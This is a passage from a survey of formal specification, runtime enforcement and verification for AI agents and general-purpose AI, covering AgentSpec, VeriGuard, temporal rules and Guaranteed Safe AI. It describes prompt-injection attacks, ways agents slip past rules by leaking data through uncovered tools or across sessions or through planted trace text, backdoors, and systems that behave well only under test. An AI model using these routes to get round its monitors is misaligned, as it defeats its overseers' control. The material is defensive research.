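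| Verdict | Satisfied | Violated at step 3 |

Trace A satisfies the rule because the outside email came before the agent read the record. Trace B violates it even if the email only confirms a delivery date. The rule doesn't depend on the email's content, so it is easy to check, but it also blocks harmless messages.

In a third trace, the agent reads the record and pastes it into a shared document that outsiders can open. The record has leaked, but the trace satisfies the formula because no step is a send_outside. The author could add sharing to the list of forbidden calls, but calendar invitations and web searches can also carry text out of the company. If each session counts as a separate trace, an agent can even get around the rule by accident. It might save the record in a note during one session and email the note to an outsider in the next, and the second trace wouldn't contain the read.

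It is safer to list what the agent may do after reading a record:

always (read_confidential ⇒ always (read_confidential or read_calendar or send_inside or done))

A tool the author forgot is now blocked instead of allowed. But a permitted call can still have an effect its name doesn't suggest. An inside address may belong to a mailing list with outside members, so "inside" needs a designation, as "under construction" did. And if the permitted tools include one that runs arbitrary commands, the formula permits almost anything.

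### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. One of their examples concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent must ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. Other rules can stop the agent, make it perform a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec can check rules before an action, after the state changes, and when the agent finishes.

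The condition is_to_family_member is a Python function that somebody has to write. If it compares only first names and the user has a son called Bob, it will also let through a transfer to a colleague called Bob. AgentSpec guarantees that the chosen response follows whenever the conditions evaluate to true. To conclude that no money leaves the family without approval, a developer also has to assume that the function is correct, that the agent has no other way to pay, and that the transfer tool pays the person named in the call.

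Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 kinds of risky instruction, 30 of each | Rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs |
| Simulated household robot | Ten kinds of hazard | Hazardous tasks carried out fell to 0% in every category |
| Automated car | Eight scenarios in which the car broke a traffic law or got stuck | All runs complied |

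For code, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules caught 333 of them (79%). Of the other 89, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not produced the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules caught 91%. Most of the remaining 31 misses were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs. Human reviewers then allowed 58 of the 333 caught programs because they were harmless.

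The robot still completed 54.26% of its safe tasks, compared with 58.62% without the rules. A single rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, prevented 96 risky scenarios. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. The 0% therefore shows that the language can express rules against these hazards, but not how many hazards a developer would miss in a real kitchen.

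Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which caught 87% of the risky code. Some of these rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent harm from pouring liquids, which banned all pouring and so stopped the robot from watering a plant.

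### VeriGuard

AgentSpec runs its Python conditions without proving anything about them. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. The user writes a request in English, for example that the agent must not email addresses outside the company, and the system proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", and a separate list of constraints that the function must satisfy.
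2. Another step looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verification tool for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another revision.
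5. At run time, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text, and the function decides whether the action may go ahead.

Like the proofs about ACAS Xu, the proof in step 4 shows that a postcondition holds whenever a precondition does. For the email request, the precondition could be that the function receives a list of addresses, and the postcondition could be that it returns "deny" if any address is outside the company.

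The guarantee therefore covers the path from arguments to decision, but a language model handles what comes before and after. Suppose the agent is about to write to "Dana", and the extraction step reports her company address. If the email tool then looks up "Dana" in a contact list and finds her private address, the message leaves the company with the approval of a correctly proved function. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof is only as sound as the constraints, which users must check by hand. (Errors in translating English into logic are common; see "Checking that a specification says what was meant".)

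VeriGuard stopped every attack in a benchmark of prompt injections and other attacks, run with four language models. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. A simpler defence, which asked a language model directly whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler defence, by 12 to 23 percentage points.

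These results provide little evidence of the proof's value, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the attack rate reached 0% before they added formal verification. A proof is most useful for inputs that nobody tested, so a benchmark measures its benefit poorly. VeriGuard made no mistakes on a second benchmark, on access to hospital data. On a third, on restrictions on web tasks, 3% to 5% of its decisions were wrong.

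What happens after a "deny" made a large difference to how much work got done. These are averages over the four kinds of attack with one of the models:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
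| Ask for a new plan and block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

### Rules that depend on history

The rule about confidential records depends on what happened earlier in the trace. A developer using AgentSpec would have to program a condition that tracks earlier reads. In *AgentLTL* (2026), developers instead write temporal rules directly over tool names and arguments, and the same rules are used to score recorded runs and to block calls in live ones. *MENTOR* compiles its temporal rules into a game between agent and environment, much like the games used to build shields. It uses a language model to turn the task and some tool outputs into formal events, so its guarantee assumes that the model labels them correctly.

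Kekatos and colleagues asked how well general rules of this kind would work on existing records of agents. They wrote five, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action. The one for destructive actions is

always, for every a: destructive(a) ⇒ once approved(a)

where "once" means at this step or an earlier one. If an agent searches a database, reads an entry, gets confirmation and deletes the entry, the rule is satisfied. If it deletes the entry without confirmation, the monitor reports a violation.

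Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs by GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded, but also 29.3% of 123 runs without any attack. For banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%, because the recorded runs contain no approvals and the rules therefore flagged every payment. A search for words like "pay" would have done just as well. They conclude that rules at this level are suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions.

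Timing also limits their use. Only 52.4% of the successful attacks triggered a rule before the final harmful call. Another 17.7% triggered one at that call, which is early enough only if the checker can stop the call before it runs.

A rule can separate good payments from bad ones more accurately if the trace records where the agent got the payee's details. But an attacker can write some of the text in the trace. In one test, a single planted line defeated a simple check of the payee's origin in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only details that the agent had obtained from the proper lookup eliminated the problem without adding false alarms. The specification should therefore state the assumption that the trace is truthful and explain who can write to each part of the trace.

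### Safe success rate

A checker that refuses every call prevents all violations, just as a car that never leaves the garage never hits anyone. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measure safety and usefulness together with the safe success rate. For n tasks, it is

(1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

where successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one rule along the way. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 60, its safe success rate is 45%. The measure gives the same score of zero to an agent that politely gives up and to one that deletes a database and then fails, so developers should report violations separately as well.

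Dantas and colleagues made this measure central to their review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce them, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. No approach in the review was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and harmless to the agent's usefulness.

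The review is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source of numbers. One reviewer did the original screening. When three of the review's authors repeated the search in September, they unanimously accepted 11 studies it had not included, ten of which already existed at the time of the first search. Two of its best-known findings about enforcement each come from a single study, and both look different in the original.

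*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour by household agents. Its monitor used a Markov chain learned from recorded runs to estimate the probability that an agent would stay safe. If this fell below 90%, the monitor warned the agent and prompted it to reconsider. The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, or about one in seven. The task completion rate also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. Dantas and colleagues at one point give the completion rate as 80.4%, but that is a percentage of the original rate. When the monitor stopped the agent instead of warning it, only 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but the agent completed just 10.42% of its tasks.

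Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but the published bounds they cite require at least 185 for a statistical guarantee. Even that guarantee wouldn't cover a poor choice of states. For example, the chain can't predict a fire if no variable records whether the stove is on.

The second finding concerns agents that handle airline bookings and retail orders. Sah and colleagues report that a checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues take this as evidence that enforcement lowers safe success, a claim they give their lowest certainty rating. The original results don't support the claim even at that rating, because the safe success rate was already between 0% and 2.6% without any checker, and was between 0% and 4.7% with the checker that was given the company's policy.

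This study shows that blocking an action doesn't teach a weak agent to find a permitted one, and that checking at least doubled the number of tokens the agents processed. It gives no reason to think that blocking unsafe actions makes capable agents useless. The agents used two small open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, which completed at most 29% of the tasks even when violations didn't count, and the checker was a prompted language model, not a formal rule.

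Enforcement can also improve task performance. Agent-C, another system in the review, applies temporal rules while the language model is still writing a tool call, which steers the model towards a permitted call. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Leaving the model unspecified

All of these systems constrain an agent's actions, but none of them specifies the language model. Developers could go further and prove the checker, the permission system and the tools correct, while still treating the model as a black box. It is unclear whether that would be enough to ensure safety.

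There is a short argument that it would:

1. Every tool call passes through the checker.
2. The checker refuses any call that would make the trace violate φ.
3. So every trace satisfies φ, whatever the model proposes.

Both premises concern ordinary software, for which proofs have recently become much easier to produce. Nobody has to define good reasoning or predict what the model will do. The proof still holds after retraining, a switch to another model or a successful prompt injection. It can also limit the damage from decisions whose quality can't be expressed in a formula. If an agent may make at most three payments a day of up to £500 each, it can't lose more than £1,500 a day, however badly it chooses.

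Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that every agent remains bounded by its permitted actions, interfaces, permissions and computing resources. Security experts also see promise in this approach. In a survey of priorities by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, they ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. (Some of the authors work for companies that sell related services, which they disclose.)

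The opposing argument is that the permissions that make an agent useful also let it do harm. An agent that may pay invoices can pay a forged one for £400. To forbid this, φ would need a predicate true of exactly the genuine invoices, which is no easier to write than Ped(x), the predicate for images that show a pedestrian. Kekatos and colleagues likewise say that their method does not cover rules about the meaning of free text.

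Some harm doesn't involve a forbidden call. Suppose an agent may only read test results and write a summary. If it leaves out the one test that failed, an engineer may approve a faulty valve. The engineer takes the harmful action, and the checker has no rule against an incomplete summary. Another objection, from Foster's account, is that agents work in open environments that nobody has completely modeled. If a tool can run any command or visit any website, the second premise fails in practice because the checker can't tell which calls would violate φ.

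The first argument is valid, but its usefulness depends on the agent's job. For an agent that only sorts email into folders, a proof about permissions covers nearly everything that could go wrong. For one that runs a company's accounts, the proof covers the size of the losses but not whether the payments are right. As agents take on more varied work, a growing share of the requirements falls outside what such a proof can cover, and developers still have to meet those requirements by testing the model, reviewing its work and training it well.

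Developers can make an agent's behavior easier to specify by giving it narrower tools. A function that restarts one named server is much easier to specify than one that runs any command, but an agent with only the narrow function can't fix a problem that nobody foresaw. Some researchers would instead keep the broad tools and try to specify all of an agent's effects on the world (see "Formal guarantees for general-purpose AI").

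## Formal guarantees for general-purpose AI

A rule over tool calls can stop an agent from emailing outsiders, but it can't establish that the emails the agent does send are harmless. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to get guarantees about the consequences of an AI system's actions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate quantitatively how safe an AI system is, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations do. The proposal has the same structure as Seshia's question, S ∥ E ⊨ φ, and Seshia is one of its 17 authors, along with the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

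### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, so it is an environment model under another name. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification in the world model. They add three conditions:

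1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier's result is quantitative, such as a proof or a bound on a probability.
3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximates where feasible.

Suppose an AI system plans the output of every power station on an electricity grid, one hour at a time. The world model gives the possible loads on each line under a given plan, allowing for uncertain demand, changes in the wind and equipment failures. The specification requires that, with probability at least 0.999999, no line carries more than its rated load during the hour. The verifier computes bounds on that probability for each plan.

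Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version:

m: S × A → sets of probability distributions over O × S
ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]
V: Π × M → subsets of [0, 1]

Here S, A and O are the sets of world states, actions and observations, Π is the set of policies (rules for choosing actions), and M is the set of world models. Because m returns a set of distributions rather than one, it can combine probabilities with open choices, as an interval MDP does. ψ(π, m) is the degree to which policy π meets the specification in world model m, and V(π, m) is the verifier's estimate of it. The system is guaranteed safe if this estimate lies within limits fixed in advance. For example, a grid plan passes if V returns the range 0.9999995 to 1, but fails if V returns 0.98 to 1, even though the true probability may be 1.

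The definition leaves open how the AI system works. A verifier can check each hourly plan without analysing the neural network that produced it, just as a proof assistant can check a proof from an untrusted language model. If a plan fails the check, a conventional controller takes over. This arrangement, often called a gatekeeper, requires no proof about the large network itself, but it relies heavily on the world model and the specification.

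### Levels of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if developers built it successfully. The examples in their tables are only illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions remain implicit in the training data | The planner has learned from past plans |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the load on each line |
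| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | The generator must give enough weight to the engineers' own model |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers have checked every equation for lines, stations and demand |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof derives the heating of the lines from basic physics |
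| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Decompressing a compressed meter log returns the original log |

Moving from a black-box simulator to an audited model matters most when conditions are new. If a simulator predicts that a power line will hold on the hottest day on record, nobody can tell whether it has learned how heat affects lines. In an audited model, an engineer can find the equation that links temperature to capacity and dispute it. Developers can also model some parts of the system, such as sensors, more rigorously than others, such as customers.

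The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Take a machine that synthesises DNA to order:

| Level | Specification | Example for the DNA machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The machine makes whatever a customer orders |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system | A panel reviews a sample of orders |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Make nothing dangerous" |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | The machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens |
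| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some human concepts | The machine never makes a sequence that a network classifies as a pathogen |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Virologists check an AI-written rule for each family of viruses |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of which sequences could harm people |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The machine never acts against anyone's interests |

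The pathogens are listed as strings of letters, so engineers could write the level 3 rule now. That rule would allow a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. A level 6 specification would forbid that virus too, but somebody would first have to define harm in terms of DNA.

Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 use various kinds of testing, and levels 6 and 7 add methods that would cover every input if they ran forever. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it has left uncovered when it stops, and at level 9 it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. A formal proof counts as level 9, or as level 10 if people can read and check it. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low one on another, since a level 9 proof that uses a level 1 world model applies only to a simulator.

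### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

Machine learning researchers often express goals as rewards, which can be unbounded. If a grid planner earns a point for every pound it saves, it can always earn more, and the last few points may come from plans nobody would want. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications. They want specifications that can be satisfied completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure".

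One concern is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a system that has to minimise reported power cuts could do so by making them harder to report. If the target is instead at most five reports a year, the system gains nothing by suppressing reports once it has met that limit.

A bounded score isn't enough. If r is the amount of spare generating capacity, the score 1 − 1/(1 + r) never reaches 1, but adding capacity always raises it. A threshold solves this. If the specification requires only a score of at least 0.99, a planner with r = 99 has fully satisfied it.

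### What tests can establish

The case for guaranteed safe AI has three premises:

1. Testing alone can't give high assurance that a very capable AI system is safe.
2. A guarantee about outcomes needs a world model and an exact definition of the outcomes to avoid.
3. Every argument that a system is safe assumes something about the world, so developers should state their assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that developers should work on world models, specifications and verifiers, alongside cheaper methods such as testing.

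They support the premise about testing by pointing out that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer or attacker can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. A system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Even without deception, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at most one action in a million causes serious harm. The trials would also have to match the conditions of deployment, which a powerful AI system is likely to change.

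The best-known critique of the proposal is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson notes that no engineered physical system comes with a proof of how it will behave in the world. Failure rates for bridges and drones are estimates, mostly from past experience. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing software for bugs, but the check didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

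Dickson also says the advocates hope for failure rates of 0%, which is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition accepts a bound on the probability of failure. But the bound still depends on a world model that only observation can support, which fits their own historical example. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the figure below 0.4%. Engineers achieved this with good models and safety margins, without proofs about particular bridges.

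Testing a world model has one advantage over testing the AI system directly. Engineers can measure how a power line heats up without letting an AI system run the grid, and the system can't behave differently to influence the result.

### Defining harm

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. The same chatbot answer about medicines may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, so the premise that verifying outcomes requires a world model is hard to dispute. It is less clear that developers can provide the model and the definition this requires.

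Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph posted with the wrong date can mislead people, so a definition of misinformation based on whether the photograph is real would miss it.

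Developers could try to learn a definition from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't uniquely determine people's preferences. For example, someone who always chooses the cheaper of two safe medicines doesn't reveal how much risk they would accept to save money.

They respond to the difficulty of specification by arguing that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that another method avoids the problem, but it doesn't make harm easier to define. The comparison is also limited, because a company that trains a chatbot on human ratings relies on an imperfect measure of harm but doesn't have to present the result as a guarantee.

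In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. These problems are hard in the worst case, though software solves many large NP-complete problems in practice. Vagueness is the more serious obstacle to specifying "harm", because a faster computer can't settle which borderline cases should count.

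### Modelling people, biology and other software

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically, which keeps the proof sound but can make it useless, as when the model lets pedestrians step into the road at any moment. If the model lets a chatbot's user do anything, the verifier will reject even a soup recipe, because the user might burn someone with the soup.

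Biology raises the same problem on a larger scale. Dickson reports that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms. He estimates that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating years in the lives of about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the requirements of such proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

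A commenter on Dickson's essay calls its objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires no simulated bodies. That is true of one passage, but the objection does apply to another of their examples. In that example, an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound, using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. A conservative verifier could avoid an exact simulation by rejecting every sequence it couldn't clear, but it might then reject most useful medicines.

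A model also needs data about the starting conditions. Dickson cites Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain, which took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at the same resolution would take 1.4 million petabytes. A verifier doesn't always need exact starting conditions, because it can allow for every state consistent with the measurements. This may add only a few degrees to the range of possible temperatures for a power line, but the possible states of a brain would include some that lead to opposite reactions to the same message.

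Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life and that engineers have formal models based on them. Even if he is right about the laws, computing their consequences is a separate problem. One commenter who agreed with him on the physics noted that direct simulation of quarks and gluons seemed limited to about two particles of an atomic nucleus, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. For larger systems, scientists use approximations, many of which they justify by experiment.

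Other software that a program interacts with is also hard to cover in a proof, even though its behaviour is exact. Another commenter asked how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. Each request may look harmless, and the proof would need a model of every system the program might reach. That is much harder than proving that the program follows its own specification.

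Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general claim that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system can cause the most feared disasters only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires the world to be predictable. They conclude that if AI is powerful enough to be that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. But the world may be predictable enough for a dangerous system and not for a verifier, because the system needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while the verifier has to bound the effects of every plan it approves.

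### Gaps that an optimiser can exploit

The premise that developers should state their assumptions is the strongest of the three. Regulators and the public can challenge an assumption only if they know about it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the practice in other dangerous industries, where developers must list the assumptions behind a claim that a plant meets the accepted level of risk. Stating assumptions could also help countries that don't trust each other, because each could check the other's proofs.

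A capable AI system may be especially good at finding cases where a stated assumption is false. Suppose the grid's world model omits an old transformer, so one plan in a million is approved even though it is dangerous. A system that chose plans at random would seldom pick one of these. But overloading the transformer saves money, so a system that searches a billion plans for the cheapest approved one may well pick a plan that overloads it, even if the system intends no harm.

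Dalrymple and colleagues use the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound to allow for errors in the world model. But an ε measured on ordinary plans may be far too low for plans that an optimiser has selected. A safety specification that can be fully satisfied doesn't remove this problem, because the optimiser still selects plans for its other goal, saving money.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether observations fit the world model, keeping a trustworthy backup controller, and approving the system for only a limited time before verifying it again. For the grid, a monitor could detect that the transformer is hotter than predicted. These precautions help most when harm develops slowly. They help less once a customer has received a DNA sequence or millions of people have read a message.

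Dickson also argues that a buyer has to know that the machine they get matches the one described in the proof. It could have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer at all. He concludes that such guarantees would require intensive and continuous physical inspections. Proponents would address this by building systems from sensors, memory and processors that reveal tampering. This may be an improvement, but it moves the inspections to the factories that make those parts rather than removing the need for them.

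### An incompleteness argument

Some critics claim that complete verification is mathematically impossible. Hasan (2026) makes such an argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

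Hasan encodes an input, an AI system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem concerns any sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list. For all sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

Suppose a sound theory could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that lists the theory's proofs, stops at the first proof of this kind and prints the string x that it concerns. The program has to contain the theory's rules and the number n, which might take 10,000 bits. The complexity of x would then be at most 10,000 bits, but the theory has proved that it exceeds 1,000,000. A sound theory can't prove anything false, so no such proof exists.

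Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out proving both that x complies, P(x), and that x is complex, K(x) > n, while a verifier needs to prove only P(x). For example, under the policy "the first bit is 0", half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are common. A checker can certify any of them by reading one bit, even if the string is so complex that the checker can't prove its complexity.

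The theorem is therefore irrelevant to whether a gatekeeper can certify single actions. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action, but a fixed program would have to check those proofs. If the conclusion about fixed verifiers were right, it would rule out this remedy too.

Older results show that no algorithm can decide every question about every program, which limits formal verification. Omohundro answers that developers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems to be verifiable. A gatekeeper can also refuse any action it can't prove safe, so incompleteness makes the system less useful but not less safe.

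### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it and was its first director. According to Ammann in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

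One strand of the programme dealt with applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams were working on this strand in April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). For another strand, ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million for machine learning research, with applications due by 1 October (ARIA, 2025).

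ARIA cancelled that grant. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI had progressed faster than he expected, and that he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page *Safeguarded AI* explains that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The plan had been to offer gatekeepers as a safer alternative to general access, but companies were already selling such access. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, took over as director. Her May 2026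 thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The new focus has a precedent. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme that built formally verified flight software, including for a helicopter that carries people. Ammann writes in her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that expert attackers could not break the software. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects to find out whether AI can help formally verify widely used software and hardware. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA's call for further proposals requires them to state their threat models and assumptions. A separate team attacks each verified system.

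ARIA has reported few results so far. Its programme page describes the outcome of one project, on supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies on products. This work is useful preparation, but it has not yet produced an AI system that runs under a guarantee. The theory projects are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of them as closed and others as active. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and its cybersecurity projects are new, so it is too early to call the programme a failure. But its main aim is now to secure software against attackers who use AI, which is much narrower than guaranteeing how a general-purpose AI system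 affects the world.

### What cheap proofs change

When Dalrymple and colleagues published their proposal in 2024, the verifier looked like a major obstacle because proofs about even simple software took years of expert work. Dickson expected major help from AI only with superintelligence, if at all. Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, which he expected to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Omohundro was closer to the truth about software proofs. Language models have since written proofs about many open-source libraries. Google DeepMind's agents have also proved that Signal's core cryptographic code meets the security properties their team specified, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026).

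Proofs that take little effort to produce also help with physical systems when a good model already exists. Certificates, which are prominent in Ammann's thesis, are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The quantity g − v²/16 in the proof about the braking car is a simple example. For a grid with a neural controller, AI could search for a far more complicated certificate, and a small trusted program could check it.

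Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only verified tools couldn't compete with those who built generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that developers can reuse good specifications and tools once they exist, so verifying each new AI system should cost less than verifying the one before. Lower costs weaken Hatfield-Dodds's economic objection by making verified tools more competitive, but those tools still lack the range of a general-purpose system.

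Most of Dickson's objections still stand, because he had already granted that AI would help with proofs and saw the greatest difficulties in modelling and specification. Faster proving doesn't settle whether a misleading photograph counts as harm, nor does it supply measurements of a brain. AI can draft world models quickly, but people still need evidence that the models are right, and some of it comes from experiments that take years. Ammann accepts much of this. She observes in her thesis that as proving scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof concerns the system in question.

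Omohundro's aim was narrower than some readers had thought. When one asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he answered that he wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Verified hardware could limit how much computing power an AI system can use, and trusted programs could check the designs it proposes. The reader objected that a hostile system might build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and suggested sensor networks with provable privacy, so that rival countries could accept them as part of a treaty. He added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.
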